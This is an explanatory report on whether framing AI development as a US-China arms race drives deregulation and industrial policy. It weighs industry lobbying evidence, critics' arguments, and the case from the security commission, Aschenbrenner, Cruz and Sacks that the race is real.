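# Does talk of an AI arms race push governments toward deregulation and industrial policy?

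## What people mean by an AI arms race, and the policies in dispute

Politicians, technology executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race between countries, usually the United States and China, and many call it an arms race. In this report, "race talk" means public statements that present AI development as a contest between countries that one of them must win. People use race talk in arguments about safety rules, chip exports, copyright, electricity and military budgets. Critics say it pushes governments to drop rules on AI and put public resources behind the companies that build it. Defenders say the contest is real and policy should reflect it.

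In September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He did not specify what the winner would gain, and people who describe AI as a race have at least three different prizes in mind.

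### Three races under one name

Some people use "AI arms race" to mean a race to put AI into weapons, intelligence work and military command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "speed wins" when he ordered AI into a range of military systems, a remark that *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes as typical. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran on Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Palantir's data software, helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. A country wins this kind of race by fielding working systems before its rival does, and it can be ahead in one kind of warfare and behind in another. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) therefore treats the rivalry as several overlapping contests, including those in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare.

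Other speakers mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this view took hold among officials under President Joe Biden. The view assumes that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever gets there first will keep the lead. The case for racing is much weaker if any of these assumptions is wrong. If progress is gradual, for instance, the country in second place has time to catch up.

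Arbel and Tokson dispute the belief that a country could keep a lasting lead in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Apparently, most of what a competitor needed was to know that it could be done. On their account, the only way to win such a race permanently would be to conquer or cripple the rival. The usual reply is that an AI able to improve itself would compound a small lead into a huge one. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could happen if the gains were exponential, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow them. The o1 episode is good evidence about copying between laboratories that are already close, but much weaker evidence about a system that speeds up its own development, which is the case that matters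 most to people who believe in a decisive advantage.

The remaining prize is commercial reach, which means having as much of the world as possible run on one country's chips, data centres, models and technical standards, together known as its technology stack. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put a number on it: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Kahl and Mitre, who quote Sacks in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races in all. They add a race to spread AI through the domestic economy and a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

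These goals call for different, sometimes opposite, policies. A government that expects AGI to decide the outcome will want export controls (limits on selling goods or technology abroad) to keep advanced AI chips out of China, while one that measures success by market share will want to sell China the chips. Nvidia, which makes them, has argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes American factions still fighting, decision by decision, over which kind of victory to pursue. Saying that a policy will help win the race therefore tells readers little unless the speaker specifies the goal.

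### Whether "arms race" is the right label

In the strict sense, an arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies a more exacting definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. The growth must also come from the rivalry rather than from domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

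Scharre grants that the United States and China may be comparable and interdependent enough to meet the definition of an arms race, but argues that their spending does not meet it. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and Scharre gave a share of roughly 1 percent in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A budget share is an awkward measure here because the definition concerns growth. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. (The 2021 figure is far below Bloomberg's for 2020, which suggests that people count AI spending very differently.) But Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, and AI is too small a part of that total to raise it much, so Scharre's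 conclusion holds, at least for the Pentagon.

A simpler objection is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine and notes that most AI investment is private and unrelated to weapons. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, adds that observers of earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead, whereas there are so many statistics about AI that people can support any account of the race by choosing among them carefully.

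Scharre considers the competition better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre also warns that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to skimp on testing, citing the V-22 Osprey aircraft as an example. Schedule pressure cut the tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect from 103 to 33 before a crash in 2000 killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the example shows that haste can reduce testing, but not that race talk causes the haste.

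Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) compare the arms-race label with what governments write about AI in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, their longer article with Daniel Lambach. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and found four ways in which the label doesn't fit. The papers sometimes present AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as a source of shared gains. They describe networks of firms, universities and agencies, rather than states acting as single units as in an arms race. The governments' stated motives include economic growth and national status as well as security, and the papers present AI more often as a key technology for the whole economy than as a weapon. Schmid and colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" for a contest for technological supremacy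 in which the competitors also cooperate. However, the strategy papers cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, and Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the American state and its AI industry have drawn closer since Trump returned to office in 2025.

Under Wallace's condition about domestic forces, the United States is not in an arms race if its AI policy follows mainly from lobbying or ideology at home, however fast spending grows. But a government that mistakenly believes it is in an arms race can still change its policy because of that belief.

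### The policies in dispute

Accounts of the American side usually start in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. A US commission called for much higher federal spending on AI in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Trump, on the first day of his second term, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", that July. The Internet Governance Project (2026) recounts the disputes of 2026, which have been harder to place on one side. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to certain frontier models (the most capable of their time) for up to 30 days before releasing them to others. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls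 on two Anthropic models, then lifted them on 30 June. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, signed by more than 100 companies, opposing limits on models that anyone may download, and over a thousand employees of AI companies signed another asking for international tools to pace AI development.

Deregulation means repealing, delaying, weakening or overriding rules on AI, or deciding not to adopt proposed ones. Trump's revocation of the Biden order is a clear example, because the order had required AI companies to report basic safety information. A decision not to adopt a rule is harder to study, because there is no date of repeal and no official has to explain it. Deregulation can also take the form of federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides US state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state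 regulation of AI, but it never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

Industrial policy is government use of money, land, permits, purchases, ownership stakes or trade rules to build up a chosen industry. The Action Plan's promise to speed up AI infrastructure projects and government purchases of AI is an example. Faster permits for data centres are industrial policy rather than deregulation of AI, because they relax rules on land and power to help an industry grow.

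The same document can contain both kinds of policy, as the Action Plan does, but they need separate arguments because deregulation reduces the state's role and industrial policy expands it. Arbel and Tokson reject the race as a reason to skip ordinary regulation, but accept that a lasting American lead may well depend on public policy for chips, data centres and power. Evidence that race talk led to a subsidy would therefore not show that it also weakened a safety rule.

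### How talk could change policy

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did this in 2024 when he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in AI. If officials accept such a claim, they stop weighing AI's benefits and harms as they usually would, and for the sake of safety they accept risks that would otherwise have ruled out a policy. Hegseth reasoned this way when he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of using AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend. Csernatoni argues in a Carnegie Endowment paper that such narratives play a central role in setting policy agendas.

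When securitisation leads a government to see AI as a matter of survival, the government may either remove the rules on AI or restrict the technology tightly. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were also an exceptional measure, and they restricted an American company.

It is harder to tell whether the talk had any effect. It may cause a decision, meaning that officials would have chosen differently without it. It may justify a decision they wanted for other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation or the wishes of donors. Or it may describe facts, such as Chinese capabilities, that would have led to the same decision even if nobody had mentioned a race. More than one of these can be true at once. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation makes the related point that security hawks and large technology firms often want the same light rules, which can matter even if they aren't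 conspiring.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. After R1 appeared, Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind the Biden order. But R1 came out the same day Trump rescinded the order, so it can hardly have prompted the decision, and Sacks was justifying it after the fact. Earlier talk about China might still have contributed to the decision.

Changes of mind are stronger evidence but much rarer. If a legislator supported a safety rule, heard the argument about China and then dropped the rule, that would be good evidence that the argument caused the change, provided that nothing else had changed, such as the text of the bill or the legislator's donors. A lifelong opponent of regulation who cites China is weak evidence that the argument has any effect. Politicians in both parties talk about the race, which helps separate its influence from that of other causes. The Democratic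 Senate leader Chuck Schumer, for example, has warned that an America behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere". If legislators who share that fear still vote differently on rules, something other than the fear is dividing them.

OpenAI's comments on the planned Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and tied every proposal to the rivalry. When a company's phrases reappear in an order or a statute, the shared wording can show how an argument got there. But officials may borrow a lobbyist's words because they already agree, so copying is stronger evidence of access than of persuasion.

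Race talk is not enough to produce deregulation. The moratorium failed despite such talk, and Biden administration officials spoke constantly of beating China but still imposed safety reporting on American companies. These cases leave open whether race talk makes deregulation more likely. Judging that would require knowing how often proposed rules fail when nobody mentions China. Superville and Tang observe that even narrow attempts to impose rules on AI have collapsed over the years, which they attribute to Congress's reluctance to regulate the technology industry.

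If talk of an arms race merely reports facts, there should be evidence for what it claims. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and pressed for a rapid build-up, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts from the memoir of the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg. The "missile gap" did not exist, so the pressure came from a mistaken belief. The evidence on AI is more mixed. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, but the country's latest five-year plan refers to exploring paths towards it, and the heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they are pursuing it.

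Talk of an AI race may also help cause one. Arbel and Tokson suspect a self-fulfilling prophecy in which American officials speed up because they think China is racing, Chinese officials see this as hostile and respond, and the original claim starts to look accurate. Chinese investment that an official correctly cites in 2026 may therefore be partly a reaction to what American officials said and did years earlier.

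## The view that race talk serves AI companies

Many critics believe that race talk persists because it is useful to AI companies. They argue that American technology executives learned around 2018 to respond to proposed regulation by pointing to China, and later used the same argument to seek public money, faster permits and favourable trade rules. Few of these critics say that China is harmless.

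### From resisting rules to seeking support

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) made this case early and in detail. The institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, argued that race talk, once "a sporadic talking point," now had permanent organisations behind it. Its main example was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's 2021 report called for much higher federal spending. When the commission closed that autumn, its leaders continued their work through a privately funded group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which has called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore."

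Some of the institute's best evidence concerns antitrust law. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified in the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes, which included this response to a question about breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." At the hearing, according to Transformer, Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind them. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. The notes show Facebook preparing the China argument to meet a particular threat to its business.

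Trade groups later developed the argument. In 2021 the House of Representatives was considering several bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper presenting the bills as dangers to national security. The association argued that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, and that a duty to share data with competitors could put that data in foreign hands. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

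A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in a "global race with China." The AI Now Institute replied that China had a growing body of data-protection law and the United States had no general federal privacy law. Beijing had also been tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent while American companies were saying that antitrust would help China. The institute did not claim that Chinese law protects people well, but argued that Chinese companies do face rules, which weakens any argument that regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage against unregulated Chinese rivals.

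By 2023 the AI Now Institute considered the race "perhaps the single most productive argument" for government support of AI. Two years later it gave the name "AI arms race 2.0" to the direct investment, subsidies and export controls that officials justify by treating the progress of the dominant AI firms as a national interest. It traced these measures to the Biden administration, which had attached some conditions to its support. The Trump administration kept the support and dropped many of the conditions. According to the institute, OpenAI had threatened to move its business abroad if Washington did not help enough.

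The 2025 account is more complicated than the earlier one, and more convincing as a result. Most large technology companies had benefited from resisting privacy or antitrust law, but export controls divide them. The controls protect American AI developers from Chinese competitors but close a large market to Nvidia and to Oracle, which rents out computing power. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should produce its own AI on its own infrastructure. Many countries would need Nvidia's chips to do this.

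### How a company's interest becomes a national one

These cases share a line of reasoning. The speaker describes a company as a national asset, as in Zuckerberg's notes, so whatever hurts the company seems to hurt the country. A rule that costs the company money then looks like help to China. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Once people accept this reasoning, government support for the company looks like defence spending. Officials who would normally ask what the public gets in return for a subsidy may ask only whether it is large enough to win the race.

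People can accept one part of this reasoning and reject the rest. Schmidt's own commission disputed the idea that a strong company means a strong country, warning in its final report that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness. President Biden likewise rejected "the tolerance of domestic monopolization" as an answer to foreign monopolies in his 2021 order on competition. The claim that a rule helps China depends on whether the rule slows American companies more than Chinese ones. For example, a law that applies to every product sold in the United States also binds Chinese companies selling there, at least on paper.

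Whether government support serves the large AI companies depends largely on who receives it. Officials presented the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared data and computing power, as a way to "democratize" AI. But as the AI Now Institute pointed out, the government planned to rely on partnerships with private companies rather than build the computers itself. Much of the money would therefore probably have gone to the same large companies, and a plan that began as a response to concentration in the industry could have increased it.

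The reasoning also depends on a rival that the audience already fears, and McInerney argued in 2024 that anti-Chinese racism is one source of that fear. In McInerney's account, American coverage presents the race as a clash between two civilisations whose differences make cooperation almost impossible, and it revives older images of Asian people as devious and threateningly good at technology. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of public statements, includes clear examples. In 2019 one commentator credited China's advantage in data partly to "Confucian culture", and in 2023 an American general called the US military's approach to AI more ethical because the United States is a "Judeo-Christian society."

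McInerney compares this coverage with American alarm about Japanese carmakers in the 1980s, and connects such fears to violence and suspicion against Asian Americans. Examples include the murder of Vincent Chin in 1982 and the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions. The comparison is useful because Japan was a democratic ally, so military rivalry cannot explain the alarm about its cars. Racial fear is much harder to separate from fear of a powerful state with opposed interests in China's case. McInerney gathered articles through daily news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and closely analyzed their language. That method can show what the coverage contains, but not how common such language is or whether readers would have been less worried without it.

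### One slogan, several policies

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a history of how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. A Transformer article by one of the four, based largely on the paper, traces the story through congressional testimony, advertisements, lobbying documents, press investigations and interviews with China specialists. It describes three periods in which different groups used the story to support different policies.

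After China published its national AI plan in 2017, technology companies cited a race with China to resist regulation, and defence contractors cited it to argue for more military AI. From about 2021 the most influential people in the debate expected AGI soon, and many of them worked at research centres such as RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted to deny China advanced chips, as the Biden administration later did. Since 2025 a different group, investors and executives close to Trump's White House, has used the race to argue for lighter regulation and wider sales of American technology. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

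One of the bluntest examples of race talk came from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had already told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale sells to the armed forces and would gain from the military spending that such warnings encourage. However, its $249 million Pentagon deal dates from 2022, before the advertisement.

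Anthropic is the article's main exception to the pattern of companies citing China to oppose regulation and export limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also invokes the race, but to argue for tighter controls on chips. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and has proposed that a group of allied countries advance quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Babic and Wong (2026) object that Amodei emphasises safety at home while stoking "a narrative of an arms race abroad." Chip controls are also in Anthropic's own interest, since they hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with it.

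The industry's audience for race talk now includes voters as well as officials. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026, accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to win over Americans who are critical of the AI build-out.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI made five main proposals and, in the summary of its submission, connected each of them to China.

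| Proposal | What OpenAI wanted | How China supports the request |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | Liability protection, including relief from state rules on frontier-model security, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | State laws burden American companies and are harder to enforce against Chinese ones |
| Export controls | Easier sales to friendly countries, strict controls on China and a joint ban on Huawei's chips | China will otherwise spread its own AI abroad |
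| Copyright | Continued freedom to train models on copyrighted works, and more access to government data | Chinese developers will use the works whatever the law says |
| Infrastructure | Loans, tax credits, purchase guarantees, faster permits and new power lines | Investment will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Government use of AI | Faster security approval, quicker purchasing and money for custom national-security models | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |

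Of OpenAI's proposals, the one on export controls concerns China most directly. OpenAI wanted to keep a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. But it wanted to move many more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. China would stay in the bottom tier, possibly under wider restrictions. The proposal would give OpenAI more places to build and sell while leaving its Chinese competitors short of chips.

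OpenAI makes its most dramatic claim in its copyright proposal, which says that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies lose fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The objection to a rule that binds only one side has merit, but OpenAI did not estimate how much copyrighted work adds to a model's abilities, so readers cannot judge whether losing access to it would end the country's lead. The case for overriding state laws has a similar weakness. OpenAI cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, but the relief it specified concerned rules on frontier-model security, which probably account for few of those bills.

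OpenAI cites China much more directly for some requests in its infrastructure proposal than for others. It wanted an agreement among allies to compete with China's infrastructure alliances, and possibly a national-security waiver from environmental review. It also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials prioritise certain orders, to get transformers and turbines to data centres sooner. That request would use defence policy to support a company. But OpenAI does not mention China when it proposes letting families spend tax-free education savings on electrician training, or when it suggests requiring AI companies to give computing power to public universities, which would cost the companies something.

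In its section on government use of AI, OpenAI mainly objects to delay. It wrote that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world, and that there is no clear evidence the extra time protects government data better. That argument would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Transformer is right that China appears in every main proposal, but many of the individual requests rest on other grounds. The copyright request depends on the references to China far more than the request for faster approval does.

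It is hard to tell how much the submission influenced the government. OpenAI opened it by quoting Trump's January 2025 order on American AI "dominance", so there it was repeating the White House's own language. OpenAI also said that the proposals came from, or updated, its earlier Economic Blueprint, so it wanted most of them before the White House asked. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described technology companies using DeepSeek's success to press for controversial policies. But the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and Just Security, a law and policy site, found broad agreement among submissions from industry, think tanks and others on energy, export controls and federal preemption. If one of these ideas later became policy, that would not by itself show that OpenAI was responsible.

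### Benefit, belief and influence

People who profit from a claim may still believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on AI, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Someone who believed the warning would do this, as would a cynic. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns."

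The best evidence of insincerity in the same article is from a *New Yorker* report. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." That is damaging to Altman, though it is one person's judgement. It also shows that an official heard the argument and was not persuaded.

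Evidence about the Biden administration suggests, by contrast, that senior officials believed in the race themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *Axios* reporters, who wrote that these officials were "unusually blunt in private" in saying that every move was calculated to keep China from getting ahead. If the officials had regarded the race as a convenient story for the public, they would probably have been more relaxed about it in private. Companies may still have helped to persuade them.

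If companies use race talk as a tool, what they say about the race should follow their business interests. Their positions on chips fit this prediction and are the strongest support for the critics' view. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling chips widely, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Chinese laboratories, argue for keeping them from China. But almost any AI policy helps some company, so a critic can nearly always find an interest behind it. A harder test would be whether companies ever cite China in favour of a rule that would seriously hurt their business. OpenAI's suggestion about university computing is too small, and too loosely connected to China, to settle the question.

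Whether race talk changes decisions is a separate question. Hashim, a co-author of *When the Chips Are Down*, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works." That is a reasonable inference from how often they do it, but lobbyists also repeat arguments out of habit or because clients like them. The same article quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. Such changes would be good evidence, but Andreessen opposes AI safety regulation and has reason to make his side sound persuasive.

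Race talk also sometimes fails to persuade governments. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee, although critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. The decision fits the view that companies often get what they want, but opponents of the sale had also appealed to the rivalry with China, without success.

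The critics have commitments of their own. The AI Now Institute says it exists to "challenge & reimagine the current trajectory for AI", and Ó hÉigeartaigh has been warning about the language of an AI race since 2018. Hashim edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That foundation also pays for the centre where the author of the article on the race is a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two of the research centres that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy on China. The article itself reports all this, so it criticises a network to which the publication's own funder belongs. The critics' work also overlaps more than a list of titles suggests: McInerney collected material for the AI Now Institute's timeline while working there as a research fellow. Agreement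 between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between strangers would be. (The timeline also needs checking against other sources, since it dates Zuckerberg's remark about Chinese competitors to August 2018, four months after the hearing.)

Other researchers put less weight on companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing, concludes that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the talk, because they see technology with both civilian and military uses as central to national security. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which Abiri cites as an example of bipartisan race talk, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not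 slow us down." He may have found the senators' fear useful, but they had their own reasons for it, including China's military power and its stated ambition to lead the world in AI.

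## The view that the race is real and heavy regulation would lose it

There are serious arguments behind the fear of losing to China. A federal commission made the case in 2021, a former OpenAI researcher made a starker version of it in 2024, and politicians have since applied it to regulation. They believe that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI and could succeed, and that heavy regulation at home would help it.

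### The case for staying ahead

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence grew out of a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The commissioners warned in their *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They believed China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They also called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021).

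The commissioners had economic as well as military concerns. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, argued that the country with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. It said AI had opened a new field of competition and was intensifying the old ones, so the government had to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it." Transformer reports that the commissioners wanted more money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

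In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will give whoever has it the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. He thought they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because so much research would happen in that time. If AI systems improved themselves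 very quickly, a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could perhaps even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner thought China was still a serious competitor in 2024, although many people believed export controls had ended its chances. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough, if more expensive to use. It could also build power plants quickly. In a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects waited for environmental review and permits. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal their key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers it learns in training. China had not yet made an all-out effort to catch up, but he compared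 it to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a strong competitor 18 months later.

Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. A ruler with obedient robot soldiers and police, and AI that watched every citizen, would have little reason to worry about the coups and revolts that have threatened past dictatorships.

He also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer. Developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control a new system, and only a country that was well ahead could do that without losing its lead. A country two years ahead could use some of that time for safety work, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all." Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, since each side would gain so much by breaking it. He wants the democracies to win the race and then enforce safety standards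 on everyone else, much as the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Will AI's Future be American?* in September 2025 that China had just published a plan to put AI into 90 percent of its economy, and that a Chinese victory would mean a world order of state surveillance and coercion. He thought the United States could win by regulating AI lightly, as it had the internet. In the 1990s, he argued, leaders of both parties chose light regulation and stopped the states from taxing the internet, and decades of American dominance followed.

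Cruz argues that criminal, contract, consumer-protection and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) already cover AI, so he regards the thousand or more state AI bills as duplication. He says they would burden small companies most, because only the largest have "armies of lawyers and lobbyists." His SANDBOX Act would let AI developers request two-year waivers of federal rules that hinder them. Developers would still have to manage risks and report incidents, and Congress would learn which rules agencies waived most often so that it could consider changing them permanently. Cruz cites Britain, which uses such "sandboxes" in finance and health care, and where AI that helps diagnose strokes contributed to a threefold rise in the share of patients who regained their independence.

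Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, has made a similar case. Babin (2026) wrote in February that "speed matters." In July he argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that America's strength has always been its people's ingenuity rather than central planning. Venture capitalists put about $194 billion into American AI companies in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total, and Babin wants Congress to remove barriers instead of "placing new obstacles" in front of them. He still sees a role for government, and his committee had just approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support, including his own bill to prepare federal data for training models and another to give researchers access to advanced computers.

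Some Democrats agree. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Sam Liccardo, a congressman from California, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to data-centre construction. Liccardo wants policies to help with job losses and electricity bills, but warns that "slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century."

In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, David Sacks warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could erase that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped coding leaderboards within a day. Sacks called it an example of "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi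 K3 shows*.

Sacks does think something should keep AI companies careful. He prefers product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them, to government approval of models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

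This argument works only if four things are true: China is pursuing the same goal as the United States, the American lead is small, the lead is worth having, and rules on AI would shrink it. Not all of the argument's supporters assert all four. The commission mainly wanted public money and export controls. Aschenbrenner objected mostly to rules that slow power plant construction, and he wanted a lead large enough to allow delaying a model for safety. Cruz, Babin and Sacks are the ones who claim that regulating AI itself would make the United States lose the race.

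### What China is trying to win

Cruz and his critics seem to draw opposite conclusions from the same document. The plan he mentions for 90 percent of the Chinese economy is apparently the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer cites as evidence that China is not racing to AGI. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to boost growth and deal with demographic decline. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is cautious about AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do.

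Other evidence points towards a race. The state news agency Xinhua reported in April 2025 that President Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering core technologies such as high-end chips. Transformer plays down the AGI ambitions of Chinese company heads because one of the companies, Zhipu, had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But investors have since become much keener on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to an assessment of its GLM-5.2 model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

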